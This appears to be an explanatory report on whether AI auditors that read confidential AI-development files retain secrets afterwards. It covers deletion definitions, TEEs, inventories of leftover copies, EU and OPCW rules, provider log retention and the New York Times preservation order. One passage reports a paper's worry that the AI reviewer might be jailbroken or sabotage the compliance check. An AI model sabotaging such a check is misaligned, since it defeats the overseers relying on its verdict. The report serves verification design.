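# Retention of inspected secrets by AI auditors

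## Why it matters what an automated inspector remembers

An AI auditor is an AI model, with the software around it, that reads confidential material and reports a short conclusion about it. The material may be a company's source code, the logs of a training run, or a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Governments are interested in such auditors because rules about AI development are hard to check from outside, and a human inspector with inside access learns trade or military secrets and leaves with them. An operator can wipe an AI auditor's records after it reports its answer. Retention refers to any information about the inspected material, other than the agreed answer, that survives the wipe in a place someone could read.

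AI already reads developers' internal records in bulk. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR used AI for much of the reading, which covered about 1,300 agent transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token averages about four characters of text). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000. Demand for this kind of reading may well grow. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. If two rivals agree on a pace, each will want to check the other.

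Suppose two parties have agreed that nobody will carry out a certain kind of training, and one of them wants to check the other's files for a breach in a small inspection. The inspected party, a developer or a state, owns 100,000 tokens of training code and run logs, which is about 400 kB, or as much text as a novel. The auditor is an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) running on a single GPU server, and its verdict is one of four fixed words, say *compliant*, *breach*, *unclear* or *incomplete*. The inspection is meant to expose any breach, but everything else in the files is secret, including the mixture of training data, the settings that took months to find, and the failed experiments that a competitor would like to avoid repeating.

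In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier, and point out that under some agreements each state is both at once. They describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness that would demonstrate its compliance would also make it less secure.

### Proposals for AI inspectors

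Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe what they call AI-powered zero-knowledge work, in which an AI system does a large amount of work on sensitive data and outputs only a non-sensitive result. They acknowledge borrowing the phrase loosely from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing more. Their example is an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries design together to test each other's models, in place of human inspectors who might be security risks. Because both countries helped design it, both could trust that nobody had built in a hidden way to leak information. The bot might work in a data centre that both sides trust. In late 2024 they guessed that the general technique was one to four years away, and warned that models would first have to resist jailbreaks, which are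 inputs crafted to make a model drop its instructions. Confidentiality in this proposal comes from the narrow output, the joint design and the trusted data centre. The entry for the bot does not discuss what the machines still hold after the result is released.

The newer *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies the idea to source code. It proposes that organisations at high risk of doing restricted research have an AI screen all their production and research code, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents too. Human inspectors would get only the findings that bear on compliance. The paper raises two worries, both on the inspecting party's side: whether the right review happens every time, and whether the AI reviewer is competent, hard to jailbreak and not sabotaging the check. The inspected party has a different worry, which is what the AI might retain after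 reading all of its code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access, above all theft. Most of the paper covers six largely independent ways of catching violations, from security features in chips to whistleblowers. The auditor in the example would do one part of the job the paper describes, checking that the models, data and code a state has declared have the properties the rules require.

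AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a looser version. Inspectors would use a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its data and flag possible violations for further review. Some of the secret material would still reach people.

### Inspectors who cannot unlearn

States have long relied on human inspectors. In Uppsala University's (2026) treaty data, the parties most commonly inspect each other, so the inspector usually works for the rival. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency on states' lasting fear that inspectors would spy on their industry. It also lists states' precautions. Hosts examined inspectors' equipment on arrival, escorted them throughout, and hid missiles' reentry vehicles under soft covers. Some monitors could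 watch a factory's perimeter but never go inside.

All of these precautions limit what the inspector sees. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies the same approach to AI, giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but too little to see exactly what the computers are working on. This is hard to do when the rule concerns the content of the code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that commitments to pace AI development may set very specific limits on architecture, training and deployment. Checking them would depend on access to internal systems, records and technical staff, which an inspector with such a restricted view would not have.

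Another option is to let a machine see everything but limit what it keeps. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people perceive broadly and can recall what they saw later, while programmers can write code that remembers and transmits only what the job requires, and all parties can check that code down to the byte. This argument is strong for ordinary software but weaker for a language model, because nobody can read its billions of weights line by line and prove them correct. Fortunately, what the system forgets depends mostly on the ordinary software around the model.

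An AI auditor that fails to forget what it inspected can leak more than a human inspector could. A person who spends a day with 400 kB of code remembers the gist and a few details, but a machine that retains anything may retain the whole text exactly, in a form that is easily copied.

Cryptography lets an owner prove single facts about files without anyone reading them, but the inspecting party has to know which facts to ask for. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and obtains proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, but the item is an elephant. An inspecting party that has never seen the code is in much the same position, which is a reason to let it read the files.

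### Forgetting as a move in a game

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. Sellers expect this and show little or nothing, so trades that would have helped both sides never happen. Inspections pose the same problem, except that the party revealing its information receives a verdict instead of a payment.

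Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask what would change if the buyer could forget. They imagine a pill, X, that erases chosen memories, and add it to standard game theory, which assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. In one example, an agent sells a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays first and reads the list while the seller is in custody. If it doesn't want the list, it takes the pill and gets its money back. In another, two hostile countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals settle the dispute based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither can use the visit to plan an attack.

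A smaller game, credited to Wei Dai, shows that a player can benefit from forgetting. A shop sells the same item to the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer values it at the same amount on both days, between 0 and 100 cents, and the shop knows only that all amounts in that range are equally likely.

Suppose first that the shop remembers. It charges 30 cents on the first day. If the customer buys, the shop learns that this customer values the item highly and charges 60 on the second day. Otherwise it stays at 30. Customers expect this. Someone who values the item at 50 gains 20 cents in total whether they buy on the first day or wait until the second, so they have no reason to buy early. Only customers who value the item above 60 buy on the first day. They are 40% of the total and pay 90 cents over the two days. Another 30%, who value it between 30 and 60, pay 30 cents once.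 The shop earns 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 45 cents per customer on average (the paper swaps the two weights, but its total is right).

If the shop takes the pill each night, it charges 50 cents on both days. Customers then have no reason to hide what they are willing to pay, so half of them buy twice and the shop's average revenue per customer rises to 50 cents. An inspecting party could gain in the same way, because a developer that doesn't fear the auditor's memory can open more of its files.

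Stephenson and colleagues build a version without the pill. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator can't see inside. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent leaves or time runs out, the hardware deletes the session.

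Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and the investor gets nothing. With it, the inventor reveals everything and the agents split the extra 60 evenly, so the inventor ends up with 70 and the investor with 30. By the paper's first theorem, full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the agents are faithful and security is good enough. Inspection needs a stricter deletion rule than a sale, because the material should be deleted whatever the verdict, while a sale requires deletion only if the deal fails.

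"Good enough security" can be calculated for a secret split among TEEs from several providers, so that *k* of them must collude to rebuild it. If each colluder runs an independent risk *p* of detection and the penalty is *C*, the secret is safe up to a value of *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k* times *C*. With three colluders, that limit is 21 times the penalty if each runs a 50% risk, but only about 1.1 times if each runs a 10% risk. The limit therefore depends heavily on *p*, and a state that breaks into its own machines in its own building may run very little risk of detection and face no penalty it fears.

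Both schemes work only if the other side believes that the forgetting happened. Schlegel and Sun define the pill so that the other players observe it being taken. In their carpet-bazaar story, the vendor gives in because he has watched his customer swallow it. Nobody can watch a server forget, and a secret copy can be made without anything going missing. Both papers use a TEE instead, and both concede that attackers have found ways around such hardware, for instance by timing its operations. Harack thinks existing protections of this kind are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

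The inspected party must decide how much access to give before the audit runs, based on what it believes the auditor will retain. If an auditor would erase everything but can't convince the inspected party of this, it gets no more access than one that keeps everything.

### What happens in a run

A language model is stored as a large file of weights, which doesn't change when the model runs. The server splits incoming text into tokens and adds them to the context, which holds all the text the model has received and produced so far in the run. For each token, every one of the model's dozens of layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. Scher and Thiergart report that this list contains 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At that size, 100,000 tokens of training code, or 400 kB of text, produce 3.3 GB of activations at a single layer. A smaller auditor would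 produce shorter lists, but they would still take up far more space than the text.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores two lists per token for each layer, called keys and values, in a part of the GPU's memory known as the KV cache. Some server software keeps this cache so that a later request that opens with the same text can start faster.

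A language model only outputs text. When an AI auditor opens a file, the model writes a request to open it, and an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the contents to the model's context. That program may also save a transcript, leave temporary files, or store notes for a later run to load, known as agent memory. The run doesn't change the model's weights, and a new run that starts with an empty context has no access to the old one. But any copies of the secret in caches, logs and notes remain, and if someone later trains a model on them, traces of the secret can end up in its weights.

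Three tools come up in nearly every plan for showing that this has not happened.

A hash is a short string computed from a file using a known formula. In practice, different files give different hashes, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. If the inspected party hands over the hash of its training code before the inspection, it can't secretly swap in cleaner code afterwards.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from whoever runs the machine. Intel and AMD build TEEs into processors. Nvidia's recent GPUs also have one, which slowed the work by less than 7% in a test Schlegel and Sun cite.

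Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded. Before sending any secrets, the inspected party can check the signature remotely and compare the loaded software's hash with that of the version it approved.

Even with all of these in place, a secret can leak in two ways. The first is through the verdict. A single choice among four words carries at most two bits, compared with roughly 3.2 million in the files, but two bits can matter a great deal. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely confirming a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival wartime programmes away from dead ends. The parties can limit this leak in advance by fixing the list of words and the number of runs. Proposals for "trusted capable model environments", in which a model that keeps nothing between runs replaces a trusted third party, include similar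 limits on output. The second way is through whatever remains on the machines afterwards, and only this counts as retention. It has no such limit, since all 400 kB could remain.

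## Stating what must be gone, by when, and from whom

A testable deletion requirement states which traces of the inspected material must be gone, by when, and which people or institutions must be unable to read them. Nobody could test a clause such as "the auditor shall not retain confidential information", because it doesn't specify whether a list of file names counts, whether a backup that expires in ninety days is a breach, or whether an encrypted copy is a breach if the key no longer exists. The developer needs to decide first whom the requirement protects against, because a rule that works against a thief may not work against a court.

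### Who might read the leftovers

The inspecting party is the most capable reader of leftover data because it understands the material, may own the server, and can spend months examining a disk. Everything must be gone before it next has the machine to itself, so a calendar deadline is of little use. Encrypting the leftovers doesn't help much either, because the inspecting party may have kept the key, and a state can store an unreadable file for decades in the hope of breaking the cipher.

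The model's provider is the company that trained the model inside the auditor. In the running example, the provider receives nothing as long as the server has no outside connection. An auditor that calls a commercial model over the internet sends the provider all 400 kB. The inspecting party then can't keep a deletion promise on its own, so the requirement must either bind the provider too or forbid the connection.

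A thief could strike at any time and take whatever is stored then, so how long a copy is kept matters as much as its size. Someone who steals an encrypted disk rarely gets the encryption key too, so destroying the key is nearly as good as erasing the disk.

A court can order the auditor to hand over what it holds, including keys, or to preserve logs it had promised to delete. The safest rule is therefore to bar the auditor from storing a copy at all.

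Later runs of the same auditor are easy to overlook as recipients of a secret, because no person reads it. If the auditor saves a note on Monday and loads it on Tuesday while inspecting a competitor, Monday's secret could influence Tuesday's verdict or end up in a file that the competitor sees. The model can also use cached numbers that mean nothing to a human. The next run must therefore start from the same agreed state, byte for byte, whatever the auditor read before.

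### Comparing with a machine that never saw the files

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem with personal data. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, asked how an honest company can tell whether it has deleted a customer's data. Their principle is that deletion should leave the company in the state it would be in if it had never received the data.

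They make this exact by comparing two imagined histories. In the real one, a customer gives data to the company, the company carries on dealing with everyone else, and the customer then asks for deletion. In the ideal one, the customer stays silent throughout. At the end, an examiner *D* looks at everything in the company's memory, together with everything the outside world has seen of it, and answers 1 or 0. The company complies if, for every possible *D*,

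|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks towards zero very fast as the designers raise the system's security setting. In the statistical version of the definition *D* has unlimited computing power. A weaker, computational version allows only examiners whose calculations are feasible.

Garg and colleagues' definition requires a company to delete derived data along with the originals, because a processed version may contain most of what went into it. They note that this is stricter than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company must also remove traces of the deleted data from its storage. If files lie side by side on a disk, for example, the gap left by a missing one may reveal its size and even its owner. The company can't pass the data to outsiders unless they also delete it on request. The paper's "conditional" definition covers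 that case, and would suit an auditor that rents its model from a provider.

An inspection needs a different ideal history, since everyone knows that the inspection took place and the inspecting party keeps the verdict. Garg and colleagues sketch a suitable variant, in which the customer sends messages of the same kind with different contents instead of staying silent. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue more broadly that deleting data and hiding that it was ever there are separate goals. Data structures can meet their looser definition if they don't reveal the order of past operations.

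Under this definition, an AI auditor has retained nothing beyond its verdict if a program given only that verdict (for example, the word *compliant*) could fake the data left over from the inspection so well that no examiner could tell it from the real data, even with access to the original files.

The same condition can be put in bits. Call the secret files *S*, the leftovers or residue *R*, and the verdict *V*. Then

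I(*S*; *R* | *V*) = H(*S* | *V*) − H(*S* | *R*, *V*)

The first term on the right is an examiner's uncertainty about the files, in bits, when they know only the verdict. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they have also studied the residue. The difference is exactly zero if and only if someone could have produced *R* from *V* without seeing *S*. In practice the parties would ask for a value close to zero. If it is 0.001 bits, and an examiner receives either the real residue or a fake one at even odds, then by Pinsker's inequality they will correctly guess which one they have at most 50.9% of the time.

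The count in bits and the comparison of histories can disagree. Suppose the server keeps an encrypted copy of the files and destroys the 256-bit key. Counted in bits, the copy still holds nearly everything, because an examiner with unlimited computing power could try every key. The computational definition accepts the copy, because no real examiner could. Against a thief that is good enough, while a developer who fears a rival state may insist on the count in bits. (The parties would then need an explicit exception for a hash commitment, which also depends on the files.)

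Rare accidents cause a different disagreement. If a crash writes all 400 kB to disk once in a million runs, the average leak is up to 3.2 bits per run, no more than if every run leaked 3.2 bits. The comparison of histories barely registers the crash, because it changes the outcome only once in a million runs. A good requirement therefore sets one limit on how often a total failure may happen and another on how much an ordinary run may leave behind.

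The definition also suggests a test. The inspected party prepares two sets of dummy files of equal length, both of which should earn *compliant*, and a coin toss decides which set the auditor reads. After the wipe, an examiner with full access to the machine and copies of both sets tries to name the set the auditor read. If examiners do better than chance over many trials, some information survived. Results at chance are weaker evidence that none did, because 50 correct answers in 100 trials are still compatible with a true success rate of almost 60%.

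Garg and colleagues make two assumptions that don't hold for an inspection. The first is that the company is honest. They point out that proving deletion is impossible in general, since a dishonest company could have made a secret copy. The second is that the company's program is the only one running on its machine. On a GPU server, the operating system, drivers and monitoring tools run alongside the auditor, so *R* has to cover the state of the whole server and everything that left it.

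### A summary, an embedding and a file name

Suppose the verdict is *compliant* and the auditor has kept a 200-word summary of the run logs. Nobody could have written the summary from the verdict alone, so it counts as retention. Its size, about 1.2 kB, is a poor measure of the damage it could do, because a competent summary picks out what a competitor would most like to know. A summary that reads "the files contained no breach" does not count as retention, because anyone who knew the verdict could have written it.

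An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which software uses to search text. Keeping one is a risk even though nobody can read it, because anyone with the same embedding model can embed a guess at the text and see whether the two lists match. Embeddings can also take up more space than the text itself. If the auditor cuts 100,000 tokens into 200 passages and stores 1,024 numbers of 16 bits for each, the index takes up about 410 kB, slightly more than the files.

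A file name alone can fail the test, because deleting the file doesn't delete its entry in the access log. A competitor who saw an entry for *sparse_router_v7_diverged.log* could infer that the developer tried a sparse router, probably at least seven times, and that training went wrong. The simplest remedy is for the inspected party to replace file names with numbers before the run. The log would still show the number of files and their sizes, and the parties can either list these as permitted leftovers or pad the files to a standard size.

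An inspecting party might want to keep some derived data, such as how often the auditor answers *unclear* over hundreds of inspections. Garg and colleagues show that a company may keep the output of a differentially private algorithm, one whose results barely change when a small part of the input does, as long as not too much of the input must be deleted. This could allow statistics from a large pool to be kept after one developer's share is deleted, but not notes on a single inspection, because all of the input belongs to one party.

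### Where the copies lie

Nobody can delete a copy without knowing where it is, and Garg and colleagues treat keeping track of copies as an implied duty. For an inspection, this means both parties agree on an inventory before the run. The inventory below covers the running example on an ordinary server not configured for secrecy. The sizes are estimates, and the defaults vary between software packages.

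| Place | Size | Default lifetime | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files on disk | 400 kB | Until deletion; the underlying data lasts until something overwrites it | Server operator |
| Text in main memory | 400 kB or more | Until the program reuses the memory or the power goes off | Model-serving software |
| KV cache on the GPU | Gigabytes | Until newer requests displace it, or a restart | Model-serving software |
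| Activations | Gigabytes per layer for a large model | Moments, unless a monitoring tool saves them | Model-serving software; whoever runs the tool |
| Transcripts and request logs | 400 kB to several megabytes | Days to indefinitely | Server operator |
| Access and error logs (names, sizes, times) | Kilobytes | Days to months | Operating system; server operator |
| Temporary files from the auditor's tools | Up to 400 kB or more | Until someone deletes the workspace | Agent software |
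| Agent memory | A few kilobytes | Indefinitely | Agent software; later runs can read it |
| Search index | About 410 kB, plus any stored passages | Indefinitely | Agent software |
| Swap space and crash dumps | Up to the size of main memory | Until something overwrites or deletes them | Operating system |
| Backups and disk snapshots | A full copy of any disk entry above | Weeks to years | Backup administrator |
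| Data sent off the server (crash reports, usage data) | Bytes to 400 kB | The recipient decides | Software vendor or model provider |
| Weights of a later model | Hard to measure | As long as anyone keeps the model | Whoever trains it |

Deleting the uploaded files covers only one line of this table, and the copies elsewhere can be larger. Suppose the auditor reads the files in 20 steps of 5,000 tokens, and each request to the model contains everything read so far. A log of the full requests then holds 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens, or about 4.2 MB, more than ten times the size of the originals.

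### The EU's deletion duty

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires some inspectors to delete the data they obtain. It covers the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, request only data they strictly need, and delete it "as soon as it is no longer needed" for its original purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left this article unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

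The duty matters because inspectors can see a great deal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's source code and weights, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's system state while using it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

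Article 78 doesn't define "data collected", so it is unclear whether the duty covers an auditor's summary or search index. It also doesn't define "needed", so an official could argue in good faith that the Commission still needs the 400 kB in 2036. The regulation gives the Commission five years to fine a developer for a given act, and each step in an investigation restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years. Litigation extends that further. A case closed on incomplete or misleading information can also be reopened, which is a reason to keep files even after a favourable result.

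Deletion must also comply with other EU and national law, some of which favours keeping records. According to the European Commission's *Document management policy*, the Commission keeps some files permanently and others for fixed periods, and opens its historical archives to the public after 30 years. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/2121* (2020) states that erasing personal data from archived records would damage the archives' integrity. The Commission's retention list for its files is still changing. It sent a new version to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in December 2025, as the EDPS's *Fourth revision of the common retention list* (2026) acknowledges. Article 78 doesn't settle whether a developer's training code could become part of a file the Commission keeps. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, on the reasons for confidentiality, lists the interests at stake but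 gives no guidance on deletion.

Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission have the same duty to delete, but the regulation also requires them to keep sensitive information available to the Commission, with no explanation of how to reconcile the two duties. Article 78 also lets authorities exchange confidential information, including with non-EU regulators under confidentiality agreements, but has no procedure for recalling those copies.

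Neither text requires anyone to give the developer proof of deletion. The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer switch off logging that could track the Commission's access, to protect the evaluation. This is sensible if the developer might otherwise learn which tests to prepare for, but those logs may also be the developer's only record of what the inspectors copied.

### The chemical weapons inspectors' rules

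Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit working chemical plants, and their rules are more concrete. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to record information that they come across incidentally and that is unrelated to compliance. They may remove only the minimum of confidential material, and a plant can keep photographs and plans under lock and key for use during visits. The annex sets no deadline for deleting what inspectors do take, and it exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff break confidentiality.

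The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2018), defines information to include whatever people or equipment perceive, derive or retain, and counts even dust and clothing as possible sources. A derived document must be classified at least as highly as its most sensitive source. The policy also notes that combining sources can produce something more sensitive than any of them, as can happen when an auditor summarises 400 kB of logs.

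Inspectors who pick up irrelevant secrets must return them to the inspected state or destroy them under its supervision. Anything they gathered counts as irrelevant by default unless they listed and copied it for that state. The policy's precautions range from changing clothes to, as a last resort, leaving equipment behind. This last resort is fairly easy with an AI auditor, because the inspecting party can leave the server's disks at the site.

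The inspection team makes the final decision on what is relevant, after consulting the inspected state. The policy sets no fixed expiry date for relevant secrets, and it leaves the methods of destruction, the register and the role of witnesses to a separate directive from the Director-General. The ban on recording irrelevant secrets "in any form" is the hardest part to apply to an AI auditor. A human inspector can look at a diagram without writing anything down, but a model can't read a file unless the server first copies it into memory. For a model, the rule therefore has to become a limit on how long that copy is kept.

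### A requirement for the running example

A requirement that closes most of these gaps might read:

> Within one hour of the verdict, and before either party is alone with the server, nothing on the agreed inventory may help an examiner tell the inspected files from other files of the same total length that would have earned the same verdict. This applies even if the examiner has unlimited time, full physical access and expert knowledge. It covers summaries, notes, indexes, logs and anything else derived from the files. The parties may keep the verdict, the date, the total length and a hash of the files. Nobody may restart the auditor until its storage matches the agreed starting state.

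The inventory must include data that leaves the server, or a single crash report could preserve what the rule requires to be deleted. The parties would also have to agree on an acceptable failure rate. They could negotiate the one-hour limit too. A longer period would give the inspecting party time to rerun a doubtful case but leave the files exposed to theft for longer.

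## Transcripts and provider logs

The one-hour limit is hardest to meet for logs, because programs write them automatically. Software that runs AI agents usually records what happened so that a user can resume the work or a programmer can trace a fault. Some of these records go to other companies.

### What the auditor's own software writes

An agent program typically saves its whole exchange with the model in a session file, including the contents of every file it opened. It may also keep a separate log of tool calls (the actions it carries out for the model) and their results.

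Telemetry is usage data that a program sends back to its maker. It usually consists of counts and timings but can include file names or commands. Error reports can contain more sensitive data, because a program that crashes while handling a file may attach whatever it had in memory at the time. Backups, often made overnight, copy all of this to another machine, where it remains after the server is wiped.

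| Copy | How to switch it off | How a lapse shows |
|---|---|---|
| Session file | Turn off session saving, or keep the program's folder in memory only | A new file in that folder after the run |
| Tool-call records | Log only the time and whether the call succeeded | A phrase from the files turns up in the logs |
| Telemetry | Use the program's opt-out and cut the network connection | The firewall records an attempted connection |
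| Error reports | Turn off crash reporting and crash files | A crash file on disk, or an attempted connection |
| Backups | Take the server off the backup schedule and turn off disk snapshots | The backup system lists a job for the server |
| Provider's abuse-monitoring copy | Only by agreement with the provider | Usually nothing that the customer can see |

The parties can use a rehearsal to check everything except the provider's copy. They put a made-up word in a set of dummy files, run the auditor, run it again and crash it on purpose, and then search every disk and backup for the word. A simple search can miss copies because Linux servers routinely compress old logs and some programs record text as token numbers, so the searchers also need to unpack archives and look for the word's token numbers. The firewall's records cover attempts to send data out of the server.

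The account someone logs in with can matter as much as the settings. In the FAQ for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, Google said in 2025 that it collected prompts, answers and related code from people who used a personal account, and that it might train its models on them. For paid accounts, Google's terms treated this material as confidential. An inspector who logged in with the wrong account could thus give Google the training code for the next model.

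### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep

If the auditor calls a commercial model through the provider's programming interface (API), the provider temporarily keeps its own copy of the exchange for abuse monitoring (checking for misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack).

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts and answers. OpenAI's Responses API also stores each answer for at least 30 days unless the customer sets `store` to false.

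Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the monitoring logs and forces *store* to false. Even with this agreement, if the auditor uploads the training code to OpenAI's file storage, builds a search index there or uses the hosted agents feature, OpenAI may keep that data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI takes another 30 days to remove a deleted search index from its servers. Putting the text directly into each request is safer. To test the *store* setting, an inspector can request an earlier answer by its ID and see whether the API returns it. Customers have no comparable test for the monitoring logs.

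Google keeps Gemini API prompts, any added context and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* as of February 2026. Authorised employees may look at flagged material. The software developer Simon Willison observed that Google's 2024 notice of the 55-day rule also allowed it to use these logs for "required legal or regulatory disclosures".

Different rules apply to customers who use Gemini through Google Cloud. As of September 2025, Google Cloud logged prompts for abuse monitoring only if the customer was on its standard online terms and had no invoiced billing account, and those customers could apply to opt out. Caching had a separate setting for each project, described in Google Cloud's *Generative AI and zero data retention*, so an inspector would have to check both whether prompts were logged and whether caching was on.

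By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days, on its own platform and on other companies' clouds. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. For Anthropic's other models, customers keep their existing terms, including any zero-retention agreements.

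Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that text is stored because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

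Businesses objected to the 30-day rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from it, but the headline overstates the change because 30-day retention remains the default. Eligible customers can get zero retention with the Fable models for a limited time, for "their own internal business applications", and Anthropic can withdraw the offer. It isn't clear that reading another company's secrets would count as an internal application. The long-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

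OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, after telling them in writing. Under one form of withdrawal, it keeps encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. Under another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. This could easily affect an inspection, because an AI developer's run logs may include the results of tests for cyberattack or bioweapon skills, and such classifiers look for that kind of material.

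AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode called *none*, in which Amazon writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage and shares none with the model's provider. If the customer picks a model that doesn't allow this mode, the request fails with an error, so the mismatch is easy to notice. In June 2026 AWS gave Claude Fable 5 as an example, since it worked only for customers who had agreed to share data with the provider. A customer who had already agreed would see no warning. Anthropic wrote that the retained data would stay within AWS, so an inspector would need to ask both companies who could read it.

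Another problem is that the inspected party didn't sign any of these terms, because the provider's customer is normally the inspecting party. A developer that wants to enforce zero retention would need its own agreement with the provider, or at least a right to see the settings. Customer-controlled storage could make things worse by moving the logs from a fairly indifferent provider to the party with the most interest in reading them. It would work better for the developer to hold the account and the storage, while the inspecting party checks that requests go to the agreed model.

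Even without exceptions, the default retention periods are far longer than one hour. If an inspection ended on 5 December 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic could hold the files until 4 January, and Google until 29 January on its Gemini API.

### The New York Times order

OpenAI promised ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days. In 2025 a court stopped it from doing so for about four and a half months.

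The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of Times articles to build its models. ChatGPT's answers were possible evidence, since they might reproduce those articles. In January 2025 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, to stop it deleting its records of these answers. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise deleted chats. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would take any such step without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

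Wang denied OpenAI's request for reconsideration three days later. The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it fair to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. Enterprise data was exempt because Wang clarified on 27 May that the order didn't reach it, and another judge could decide otherwise in another case. An inspection designer can rely much more on zero retention, because OpenAI had never stored those customers' prompts or answers and so had nothing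 to preserve.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, let OpenAI resume deleting new data. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains the news organisations had listed, wherever the users were. In its last update, on 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September 2025, under the control of a small legal and security team.

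In late 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million older ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) dates them from December 2022 to November 2024, so some were nearly three years old. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs.

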